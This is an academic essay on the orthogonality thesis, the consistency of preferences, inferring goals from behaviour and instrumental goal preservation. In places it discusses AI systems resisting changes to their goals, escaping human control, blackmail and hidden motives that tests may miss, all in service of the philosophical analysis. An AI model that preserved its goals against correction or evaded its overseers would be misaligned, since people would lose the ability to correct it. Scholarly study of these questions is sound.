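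Heylighen argues that artificial systems need such filters too. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. No system could examine them all, and the world outside chess is far more open-ended. An agent that tried to build a neutral model of everything before working out what served its goal would never act.

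This is a good argument that a capable agent must have some values, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't deny that. The filter also need not be moral. A bat's echolocation picks out insects, and a paperclip maximiser would need something that picked out steel. AlphaZero's only aim was to win, and it learned which positions deserve attention by playing against itself. Heylighen's own account of evolution also includes plenty of intelligence with unpleasant values, since he says natural selection promotes selfishness and the urge to dominate.

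Heylighen's case is stronger for large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting how human writing continues. They pick up the writers' values along with the facts. Heylighen says that such a model, asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. He puts the probability at zero, which is hard to reconcile with his warning that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He thinks training can prevent this, but if models were as unlikely to produce immoral plans as he claims, they would not need that training.

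*Value Entanglement* (2026) gives some evidence that language models mix different kinds of value. In one set of test sentences, human moral ratings had almost no correlation with objective economic value (r = 0.05), but the models' economic ratings were often correlated with their moral ones. The correlation was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano. This supports Heylighen's description of these systems, but not his view that the mixture helps make them intelligent. A model that overestimates the price of something because it is morally good has made a mistake that a better planner would avoid.

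Even if Heylighen is right about language models, the orthogonality thesis may survive. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment. On the weak version, for more or less any such pair, there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible. If the texts a system learns from count as part of its environment, Heylighen has given a reason to doubt the strong version but not the weak one, since a system might learn from something else.

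### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Part of the appeal of these objections may come from a habit of thought. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine pre-registered studies, with about 3,900 mostly British participants, on whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In four pilot studies, with 331 to 374 people each, participants expected this whether they read forecasts about AI or descriptions of a particular system. The five main studies compared an imaginary machine called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

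| Study | Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | An agent high or low in intelligence, or high or low in morality | Higher intelligence led to higher ratings of morality (ηp² = 0.11) |
| 1b | 739 | An agent before and after a leap in one of these traits | A leap in intelligence raised ratings of morality, more for OmegaAI than for Tom |
| 2a | 353 | An agent very good or very bad at achieving its goals | Higher ratings of moral competence (ηp² = 0.50) and moral motivation (ηp² = 0.16) |
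| 2b | 362 | An agent before and after a leap in this ability | Higher ratings of moral motivation, by d = 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom |
| 3 | 365 | How much such a leap would change the agent | Moral motivation expected to rise (d = 0.92 for OmegaAI, 0.89 for Tom) |

ηp² is roughly the share of variation in ratings that the description accounts for, once other factors are set aside, and d is a change measured in standard deviations.

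The last three studies bear most directly on the orthogonality thesis. In them, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. They also separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. Participants reasonably expected a better planner to have more moral competence, but they also expected it, by a smaller margin, to be more concerned about harm and fairness.

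In study 3, participants expected the leap in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes raised perceived danger, sometimes lowered it, and sometimes had no effect. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a smarter machine as better intentioned but also more able to do harm.

Myers and Everett acknowledge that these results cannot show whether intelligent machines will be moral. The results also do not quite show that people reject the orthogonality thesis, because participants said what they expected of an agent, not what they thought was possible. Someone who expects a tall stranger to be heavy can still believe that tall, thin people exist. According to Myers and Everett, more capable AI models today do tend to fit human moral intuitions better, largely because developers have worked hard to make them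 do so. A participant who had noticed this might have given the same answers without being confused about intelligence.

The studies give a reason to be careful with intuitions. If people credit a good planner with good motives even after reading a definition that leaves motives out, a philosopher who finds it obvious that a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is foolish may be doing the same. The studies also lend some support to Müller and Cannon's suspicion that "intelligence" can change its meaning in the middle of an argument without anyone noticing.

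### What a narrow definition leaves to prove

Müller and Cannon allow that kinds of intelligence may form a continuum, from the strictly instrumental to the ability to reflect on goals without limit. A Go program is at the instrumental end. It could have any goal its designers can specify, and it has no power over anyone. At the other end is a mind that surpasses people at everything, including moral insight. Such a mind would be very hard to control, almost by definition, since it would be better than people at politics, engineering and deceit. But whether it could have terrible goals depends on disputed questions about moral knowledge and motivation.

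The usual argument needs only one point on this continuum at which both premises are true. A machine much better than people at hacking, manufacturing and persuasion might be at such a point, even if it had no special insight into which ends are worth having. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence if it were superior in some strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon doubt that any kind of intelligence is both general enough to threaten humanity's existence and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection. But they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. To rule out extinction, they would have to name something that such an AI would need to cause it but could not have without reflecting on its goals.

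If intelligence is only skill at choosing means, calling a machine superintelligent doesn't settle what it can plan about, what it can affect or whether people could stop it. A defender of the argument also has to show these things. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell, with nobody to talk to, is not much of a threat. Heylighen doubts that better reasoning brings enormous power even to an unconfined agent, because many things depend on information that nobody has. For example, no machine could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when. He adds that an agent could never foresee everything that might get in its way, from termites to meteorites. That is true, but to escape human control it would only have to get past the people trying to stop it.

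An advantage of the narrow definition is that error theorists, realists and Kantians can settle most of these questions about power by looking at the same evidence. But a reader who accepts the orthogonality thesis because "intelligence" means only planning skill still needs evidence that a machine with a great deal of that skill would outwit a government.

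## What counts as a final goal and as a consistent set of preferences

Planning skill is always skill at serving some goal, and Bostrom's thesis, which pairs levels of skill with goals, takes the goals as given. In his examples the goal is already settled, because someone has built a machine to count sand or make paperclips, and the only remaining question is how well it will do so. He says little about what makes it true that a machine has one final goal and not another. Philosophers have asked similar questions about people, usually by asking whether a preference can be irrational in itself and what makes a set of preferences consistent.

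### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Bostrom's test case is Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man is a hedonist who cares about all his other future experiences, and when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone. If a dentist offers him an agonising extraction on Tuesday or a slight twinge on Wednesday, he chooses the extraction. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and no other belief about the days of the week explains his preference. Parfit calls the indifference "a bare fact" and argues that it is irrational.

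Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right that the man is irrational, provided that readers grant that he need not be unintelligent. The man may even have to plan unusually well to make his painful experiences fall on the same day of the week. In Bostrom's view, if he lacks anything, it is some sensitivity to "objective reason".

Sharon Street goes further and defends the preference itself. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that once we imagine such a man in full, with attitudes that fit together, he seems eccentric but not mistaken. Readers who find him absurd may be picturing an ordinary person who has forgotten that Tuesday is coming. Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent values, so in her view there is no further standard that he fails to meet. A realist who thinks that everyone has reason to avoid future agony will disagree. Bostrom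 doesn't have to settle this dispute, because his argument requires only that such a man be possible.

The man's preferences on any one day are consistent. We can score each possible future as minus the amount of pain it contains on days other than Tuesdays. An extraction that causes 50 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and a twinge of 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1, so he prefers the extraction. Because he always prefers the future with the higher score, his preferences never contradict one another. On Tuesday he will wish he had chosen differently, but that is a change in his preferences over time, which raises separate questions.

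### Expected utility and transitivity

Decision theory gives the usual account of what it is for preferences to be consistent. Its central formula concerns gambles, or "prospects", which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(X) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) presents expected utility theory as the view that a rational agent's preferences rank prospects by expected utility.

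Suppose a machine can follow a plan with a 90 per cent chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of yielding none, or a plan that is certain to yield 850. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the risky plan has an expected utility of 900, so the machine chooses it. If its utility is the square root of that number, the risky plan has an expected utility of about 28.5 and the safe plan about 29.2, so the machine chooses the safe plan. With either utility function, the machine always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so even the simple goal "more paperclips" doesn't determine what a machine will do when the outcome is uncertain.

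Decision theorists usually derive a utility function from an agent's preferences, rather than treating it as a part inside the agent that produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how much better she thinks Bangkok is than Amsterdam, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. A scale from 1 to 5 would represent her preferences equally well.

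An agent's preferences must meet certain conditions before anyone can summarise them like this. One is transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. This condition seems the hardest to give up. Another is completeness, which requires her to be able to compare every pair of options. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since it asks her to form judgements she may not have. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects another part of expected utility theory. She defends agents who maximise risk-weighted expected utility, which lets them give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out. She holds that expected utility theory can't capture their preferences, while Richard Pettigrew argues that it can, so it is disputed how much the theory excludes.

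### Maurice and the travel agent

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, John Broome (1993) calls someone a Humean if she believes that no preference can be irrational. This view is about rationality, unlike the Humean theory of motivation, which is about what moves people to act. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also believes that some patterns of preferences are irrational, even though each preference in them would be acceptable on its own. She thinks that people's preferences between means should match their preferences between ends, and that their preferences should satisfy conditions like transitivity.

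Moderate Humeanism seems well suited to Bostrom's strategy. On this view, a superintelligence could want anything at all, but a rational one would still pursue what it wanted in an orderly way. Broome argues that the position is unstable.

His argument turns on a traveller called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Maurice has three preferences:

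- He prefers Rome to mountaineering.
- He prefers staying at home to Rome.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home.

By transitivity, the first two commit him to preferring home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering. His preferences go round in a circle:

home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Suppose a man holds a ticket to Rome. He pays a travel agent £1 to cancel it so that he can stay at home. He then pays her another £1 for a mountaineering trip, and a third to exchange that trip for the ticket to Rome. He now has the ticket he started with and £3 less, and she can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

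If Maurice knows what is coming, he can protect himself. He can see that he would exchange the mountains for Rome if he ever had the chance, so taking the mountains really means paying to go to Rome. He would rather be at home, so he stops after the first exchange, having spent £1 on something he prefers to Rome. Gustafsson therefore describes a different pump that works on people who look ahead. The travel agent makes up to three offers, and she makes each one only if Maurice has refused those before it:

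1. He pays her £1 and keeps his ticket to Rome, and she makes no more offers.
2. He exchanges Rome for the mountains.
3. He exchanges Rome for home.

Maurice reasons backwards from the last offer. If he gets that offer, he will choose home over Rome. Refusing the mountains would therefore leave him at home, and he prefers the mountains to home, so he would take the mountains. This means that refusing to pay the £1 would send him up a mountain, and he would rather be in Rome and £1 poorer. So he pays, although he could have kept his ticket without paying by refusing every offer.

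It matters that Maurice wants to keep his money because, as Gustafsson points out, freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. Anyone who wanted to exploit a paperclip maximiser in this way would have to charge it in paperclips.

### How the cycle disappears

Maurice can reply that the travel agent has described his options badly. Staying at home instead of going to Rome is just a quiet week, but staying at home instead of going mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and he cares about that. On his description there are four outcomes, which he ranks like this:

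home, having refused Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having refused the mountains

The list begins and ends with different things, so there is no cycle and Maurice has not violated transitivity.

Redescriptions like this are often fair. Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose host offers her a choice of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. She takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences are cyclical if an outcome is only a piece of fruit. But she isn't confused. She cares about manners, and a description of her options is incomplete without them.

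But anyone can make the same move in every case by labelling each option with the alternative that the person turned down. "Home, having refused Rome" then appears only in the choice between home and Rome, and every other labelled outcome likewise appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two preferences, as B does when someone prefers A to B and B to C. If no outcome appears in two choices, nobody's choices can violate transitivity, however chaotic they are. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

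Broome considers two solutions. We could say that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but say that rationality sometimes requires them to be indifferent between the outcomes they distinguish. If it is irrational to care whether staying at home is cowardly, Maurice's excuse fails on either proposal. But both proposals imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies. If no distinction between outcomes is irrational, consistency doesn't rule out any pattern of choices, so Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to give up either her moderation or her Humeanism.

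Gustafsson's defence of money pumps supports Broome here. Someone might escape Gustafsson's pump by insisting that having Rome at a cost of £1 *when he could have kept it for nothing* is a worse outcome than having Rome at a cost of £1. To block this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues later in the book that rationality requires indifference in this case. So he needs a judgement about which differences people may care about, and he can't get it from the pump.

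The requirement to match means to ends has a similar weakness. Broome states it for someone who prefers the result of action A to the result of action B and has "no intrinsic preference" between the actions themselves. Consider a man who wants to be warm, knows that closing the window would warm him, and leaves it open. He seems to fail the requirement, but we can always suppose that he intrinsically dislikes closing windows. If no such dislike can be irrational, and nothing else limits when we may attribute one to someone, he meets the requirement.

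This makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend, since a condition that excludes nothing excludes no final goal, but it makes forecasting harder. If we predict only that a superintelligence will have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would waste its resources, we can't infer anything about its behaviour until somebody specifies which differences between outcomes it will care about. It also becomes harder to be neutral about the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. If Parfit is wrong about him because no preference is ever irrational, then on Broome's argument Maurice can't be irrational either.

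### Replies on behalf of the Humean

James Dreier replies that we should ask Maurice what he cares about. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they formed a cycle, or had noticed but didn't care how staying at home compares with the particular trip he turned down, but not if he does care. As a test, Dreier asks whether Maurice would prefer *home, having refused Rome* to mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because if he turned down the mountains he would be at home having refused the mountains. But he can imagine it, and if he would prefer home then, that explains why the fear of looking cowardly matters in the real choice.

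On Dreier's reply, transitivity rules out some sets of preferences without ruling out any single preference. A man whose preferences form a cycle, and who has no further attitude that supports the cycle, is irrational by the standard of his own attitudes, which is the kind of standard a Humean allows.

Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong results. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer the mountains to *home, having refused Rome*, and so fail the test. Another traveller, Alanis, passes it, but Mamou thinks her answer does not justify her cycle,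 because the cycle results from how she feels about Rome when she could have stayed at home. Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must consider a long list of impossible choices before they may describe their options as they see them.

These cases count against Dreier's test more than against the idea behind it. Mauricette's preferences seem reasonable because her homesickness explains them, and Dreier wanted to ask whether something a person cares about explains her preferences.

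Mamou's own defence of the Humean is simpler. Decision theory assumes that the description of a decision includes everything relevant to the agent. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, made this a requirement, so someone who cares about tiramisu must consider whether the restaurant serves it. On Mamou's view, whether a description is legitimate is a question for a separate theory of how agents represent their choices, and a Humean can accept such a theory without calling any preference irrational.

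Both replies work only if there are facts about what an agent cares about apart from the pattern of its choices. This is plausible for Maurice, who can tell us that he dreads looking like a coward, but less obvious for a machine. If there are such facts about a machine, they are psychological or computational, and error theorists and realists can accept them equally easily. Broome's remedies, by contrast, require truths about which differences it is rational to care about, and a thorough error theorist will not believe in those. Anyone who wants to talk about a machine's consistent preferences while staying neutral in metaethics therefore has good reason to side with Dreier and Mamou.

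A more relaxed response is to accept that every agent satisfies expected utility theory under some description, and to use the theory to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this response with Francesco Guala. The response avoids Broome's dilemma, but on this view "this machine maximises expected utility" describes how we have chosen to model the machine and does not predict what it will do.

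### Goals too vague to plan for

The paperclip maximiser has a reasonably definite goal. Most goals that people have, and most they would want to give a machine, are vaguer. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to decide what would count as one before she can look for the means to it. David Wiggins and other philosophers have argued that in much practical thinking, people specify an end in this way and look for the means afterwards or at the same time.

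If so, choosing means is less separate from judging ends than Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, argues that people must see their final ends as good in themselves to specify means to them successfully. Most philosophers assume instead that a person could work out the right means to her end without consulting any view she has about whether the end is worth pursuing. O'Connell argues that this assumption leaves us unable to explain how people identify means at all.

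This is plausible for the holiday, since the woman uses her idea of what would be good about going away to judge whether a week of museums counts. But it is hard to believe that it holds for every goal. A chess program finds the means to checkmate, and the rules of chess define checkmate without implying that it is good. O'Connell could say that the program doesn't have instrumental thoughts in his sense, but it can still find winning moves. His argument therefore challenges Bostrom's account mainly where a goal is too vague for a planner to recognise success without some idea of the goal's point.

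Steve Petersen applies the point about specifying ends to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he argues that a goal complex enough to be friendly to humans is probably too abstract to program directly, so the machine would have to learn it. To do so, it must in effect reason about its own goals, revising particular judgements about what would count as success and more general ones in the light of each other until they fit together, much as people do when they try to make their values coherent. Petersen adds that a superintelligence will see especially clearly that no sharp lines separate one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about what it should want might therefore include what others want, and so be ethical reasoning.

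An agent may need to reason about what its final goal means as well as how to achieve it. A machine told to improve a hospital has to decide whether shorter waiting times make up for ruder nurses, and skill at scheduling can't settle that. But which conclusions are coherent depends heavily on where the reasoning starts. A paperclip maximiser might have to decide whether a bent wire that holds no paper is a paperclip. It could do so by making its judgements about particular wires consistent with its general idea of a paperclip, without ever considering anyone's welfare.

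The step from one agent's goals to another's also needs more support. Bostrom says that software agents able to copy themselves and swap memories might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that it might then be better to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, two systems with different final values are different agents, whatever else they share. Even if the boundaries between agents are blurred, a machine would have reason to give weight to its neighbours' goals only if that blurring is a reason for concern for others. That is an ethical claim, which a realist, an expressivist and an error theorist will each treat differently.

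### Ends with no exact finishing point

Some ends stay vague no matter how carefully someone thinks about them. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, describes a man who is baking a cake and enjoys listening to the radio. His mixer drowns out the radio, so he keeps turning it off to listen. One more millisecond of radio will never ruin the cake, and at each moment he would rather listen for one more, so if he always does what he prefers, he will never finish the cake.

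Tenenbaum denies that there is an ideal moment to go back to the mixer, because how good the cake must be and how soon it must be ready are partly indeterminate. At many moments the man has clearly listened enough and clearly has time to bake, and it is rational to stop listening at any of them. On Tenenbaum's view, instrumental rationality therefore permits people pursuing an indeterminate end not to choose what they most prefer, and requires them to use that permission some of the time. The man could act irrationally over the whole afternoon without making a mistake at any particular moment.

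Tenenbaum develops the argument with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A scientist attaches an electric shock device to a woman and pays her $100,000 each time she irreversibly turns it up one setting. She can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. But at the highest settings she is in agony and would give back all the money to be rid of the device. Her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers each setting with its extra payment to the one before, but prefers the first setting to the last.

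An expected utility theorist will say that the person using the device must stop at some setting. Tenenbaum finds this implausible. Suppose her back already hurts exactly as much as the device would at that setting, and someone offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic product that will raise the pain by one barely noticeable step. If she had to stop at that setting, then other things being equal she would apparently have to refuse this money too, which seems absurd.

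Gustafsson gives the decision theorist part of an answer with the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She can therefore tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each cup with the three-lump cup. In the same way, the self-torturer could distinguish neighbouring settings by comparing each with a much higher one. This shows that there are differences for the self-torturer to care about, but not that any one of them is worth $100,000, so Tenenbaum's puzzle remains.

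If Tenenbaum is right, a perfect planner would not always maximise. He says that people who settle for enough money or a good enough cake are not compensating for limited intelligence, because there is no best combination of such ends to find. A superintelligence with an indeterminate goal would have no maximum to find either. A machine built to maximise a count of paperclips is different, because its designers have removed the indeterminacy. It is doubtful that they could remove it from "run this hospital well" without changing the goal.

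### Reading goals off behaviour

Nobody can directly observe a machine's goal, and its designers may have built something other than what they intended. One approach is to infer the goal from what the machine does. Economists often define preference in this way. According to a definition that Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, takes from their textbooks, someone prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them.

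Broome jokes that this definition will do for donkeys but not for people. Buridan's donkey stands between two equally delicious bales of hay and hesitates until it dies. A person who is indifferent between two things simply picks one, and the definition then implies that she prefers it. Broome thinks the definition is easy to repair, but the same difficulty arises for a program that breaks ties by choosing whatever comes first in a list. An observer might wrongly conclude that the program prefers items because they come first.

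Even with a repaired definition, we would not know what the agent wants. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly because he believes it is good for them, but his dentist has been hinting that it wears them out. An observer who knew only how he brushed and what this did to his teeth might conclude that he wanted worn teeth. To avoid that mistake, she has to know his beliefs, which she must infer from the same behaviour.

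A person's behaviour may not be enough to show what she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory her preferences can meet every condition of rationality and still fit two sets of probabilities equally well, even when the two sets disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Stronger conditions remove the ambiguity, but they require her to have preferences between very artificial options.

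So an interpreter needs standards that don't come from the behaviour. Donald Davidson thought that to make sense of someone, an interpreter has to find her largely consistent, mostly right about the world and attracted to what is good, all by the interpreter's own standards. If having goals depends on being interpretable in this way, there is a limit to how bizarre an agent's goals can be. The objection to a paperclip maximiser would then be that nobody could correctly describe anything as having the goal of maximising paperclips, whatever it knew about morality.

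The limit may not be very strict. Davidson's standard applies to a person's thought as a whole, and it allows for odd beliefs and desires against a background of agreement. A paperclip maximiser would share most of our beliefs about steel, electricity and the police, and its instrumental goals would make sense to us. An interpreter who saw all this could make sense of the machine having one very strange final goal.

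Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust the part of the standard that concerns the good. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science fiction magazine covers that show monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and did not consider whether the monsters would. An interpreter who assumes that an alien mind is drawn to what she considers good risks making the same mistake.

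Weaker standards seem to be enough for a forecast. An interpreter can look for the account of a machine's beliefs and goals that best fits its behaviour without becoming too complicated. The encyclopedia mentions one such constraint, a trade-off between fit and simplicity. This is why it is a joke to say, in Bostrom's example, that a car didn't want to start. We can attribute that desire to the car, but a flat battery explains the same facts and also lets us predict what will happen when we charge it. The trade-off also limits redescription, since an interpreter who invents a new outcome for every choice gets a perfect fit but can't predict the next choice. Standards of this sort are normative in the sense that people should follow them to theorise well. They don't specify which goals are worth having, and people with very different metaethical views already use them in the sciences.

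Bostrom points out that motivations may have to play a working part in an agent's decisions, so another way to check an agent's goals is to examine how it reaches those decisions. Two machines could behave identically in every test so far, one because it wants to help people and the other because it wants their approval. Looking for the simplest explanation of their behavior might not reveal this difference, but examining how they make decisions could.

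*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found their answers surprisingly consistent, more so in larger models. Whether such answers count as consistent depends on whether an outcome changes when the question lists it second or words it differently. If it does, no set of answers is inconsistent, as in Maurice's case. If it doesn't, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to have inconsistent preferences. Most people would ignore the order, which is right if they want to predict what the model will do outside the test. But even perfectly consistent answers might not reveal the model's own final goals, just as a novelist can consistently say what her murderer would choose without wanting any of it herself.

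## Whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Knowing a machine's final goal today is not enough to predict what it will do next year, because its goal might change by then. Bostrom thinks that intelligent agents will usually try to prevent such changes. An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. For example, a paperclip maximiser can predict that it would make fewer paperclips if it came to want staples instead. Wanting paperclips and foreseeing this effect are enough to give it a reason to keep its goal, even if it has no attachment to the goal itself and does not dislike change.

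The argument covers only final goals. Agents change their instrumental goals as they learn, as a traveller stops wanting a train ticket when she hears that the trains aren't running. For software, Bostrom thinks that preserving final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as the other copies have the same final goals.

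He also describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might want to make a good impression on others who can inspect its goals. For example, a machine whose partners fear it will cheat could make keeping its agreements a final goal and let them check. Others may simply care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to please or thwart those others. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is moved by compassion. Finally, goals take up storage, so it might delete part of one that will almost never affect a decision.

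People seem to let their goals change more freely than this. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one and expect to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already value becoming a person who cares about someone else, or value an experience of parenthood that includes the change. That may be true of many parents, but an observer can nearly always think of an earlier goal that a later one serves. If every change counts as serving an earlier goal, no change could count against the claim that agents preserve their goals. A parent who doesn't mind what she will want in ten years is a better test, and such people don't seem rare.

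### Judging a new goal by the old one

In Häggström's version of the argument, a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still how many paperclips would result. In most situations, keeping its goal would result in more paperclips than switching.

He then describes a situation in which the paperclip-maximizing machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If the machine obeys, the kidnapper will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The kidnapper can read the machine's source code, so pretending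 to obey won't work. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

Häggström notes that the machine would do this under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It might refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory meant partly to protect agents against blackmail.

The ultimatum is consistent with the standard argument, because the machine gives up its goal for the same reason that it would normally keep it. But it shows that keeping the goal is only a means to achieving it, and that the machine will give the goal up when doing so achieves more. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, claims that a system fixated on maximising its utility function would never choose an action that it foresees would alter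 that function. "Never" is too strong if a kidnapper can offer the machine enough paperclips to outweigh those it would lose by changing its goal.

Häggström's version also assumes that the old goal is the only standard the machine can use while it deliberates. His own Moral Realism Tall Order would supply another standard. Even if there are no moral facts, a machine might compare goals by how well it would achieve each one after adopting it. By that standard, a very easy goal would rank above making paperclips.

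### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent might keep a goal because the goal is good. But defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on this, because their thesis is supposed to cover agents with almost any ends, including ends that nobody has good reason to choose.

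This rules out some of the most persuasive examples of goal preservation. A pacifist will refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, but his belief that killing is wrong gives him a reason to refuse it apart from any interest in achieving his present goals. Southan and colleagues point out that the instrumental convergence thesis is not supposed to assume moral realism, so its defenders can't assume it when they argue for goal preservation. The point extends beyond realism, since an expressivist who disapproves of killing would also refuse the pill because of a moral view, not because of skill at choosing means. Examples based on prudence have a similar problem. A woman who gives up music may be less happy, but that gives her a reason to keep playing only because she has well-being to lose, and a machine may have none.

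The example of Ronya illustrates the timing problem, setting aside moral and prudential reasons. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She doesn't miss a chance to eat cake on Monday night, because nobody is offering her any. She does miss a chance on Tuesday, but eating cake is no longer her goal. So there is no moment at which she has the goal and fails to take the means to it.

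Southan and colleagues claim that an agent that drops its goal does not thereby violate means-rationality. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually gives an agent a better chance of achieving it. How plausible their claim is depends on whether means-rationality is a wide-scope requirement, which an agent can meet by giving up the end, or a narrow-scope one. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, explains that the usual statement of the instrumental principle is ambiguous between the two. On the wide-scope reading, Ronya has done nothing wrong. On the narrow-scope reading, anyone who has the end ought to take the means, and she can't comply by giving up the end. But the requirement applies to her only while she has the end, and she doesn't have it when her friend offers her the cake.

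The wide-scope reading may be too lenient toward people who drop their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* mentions an objection about the symmetry between different ways of escaping incoherence. Suppose a student intends to pass an exam and knows that she must revise for it, but then stops caring about the exam because revision is dull. Her attitudes are now coherent, as they would have been if she had revised, yet revising seems the more rational way to make them so. If it is, an agent might be open to criticism for dropping a goal even if the agent is never incoherent. But the critic has to explain what was wrong with dropping the goal, and "she had good reason to pass" is a claim about her ends.

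### Marian and the goal-preserve button

The timing argument is less convincing when an agent knows in advance that it will lose its goal. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. She doesn't paint on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal.

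According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. Critics reply that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses, so her decision is a typical case of instrumental irrationality.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent would normally violate means-rationality by ensuring now that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be irrational to throw away her only brush on the first evening, because the next day she would fail at something she still wanted to do. But they make an exception when the agent will lack the goal itself. If Marian no longer had the goal by the next day, she would not be failing at anything she still wanted to do.

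The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because instrumental irrationality depends on whether someone intends the means they believe necessary while they have the end, not on whether they achieve it. A man who intends to catch a flight, believes he must leave home by nine and stays in bed is irrational even if the flight is delayed without his knowledge and he catches it. On the first day, Marian has the end but does not intend the means she believes necessary.

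The reason for the exception would also excuse agents who are irrational. Suppose a dying man intends his daughter to have his house and knows that she will get it only if he signs a will today, but he doesn't sign. He is irrational today, even though he will be dead when she fails to get the house and so will never fail at a goal while he still has it. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception covers only agents who lose a goal, not those who die. But their reason for it, that the failure comes too late to be the agent's own, applies equally to the dying man.

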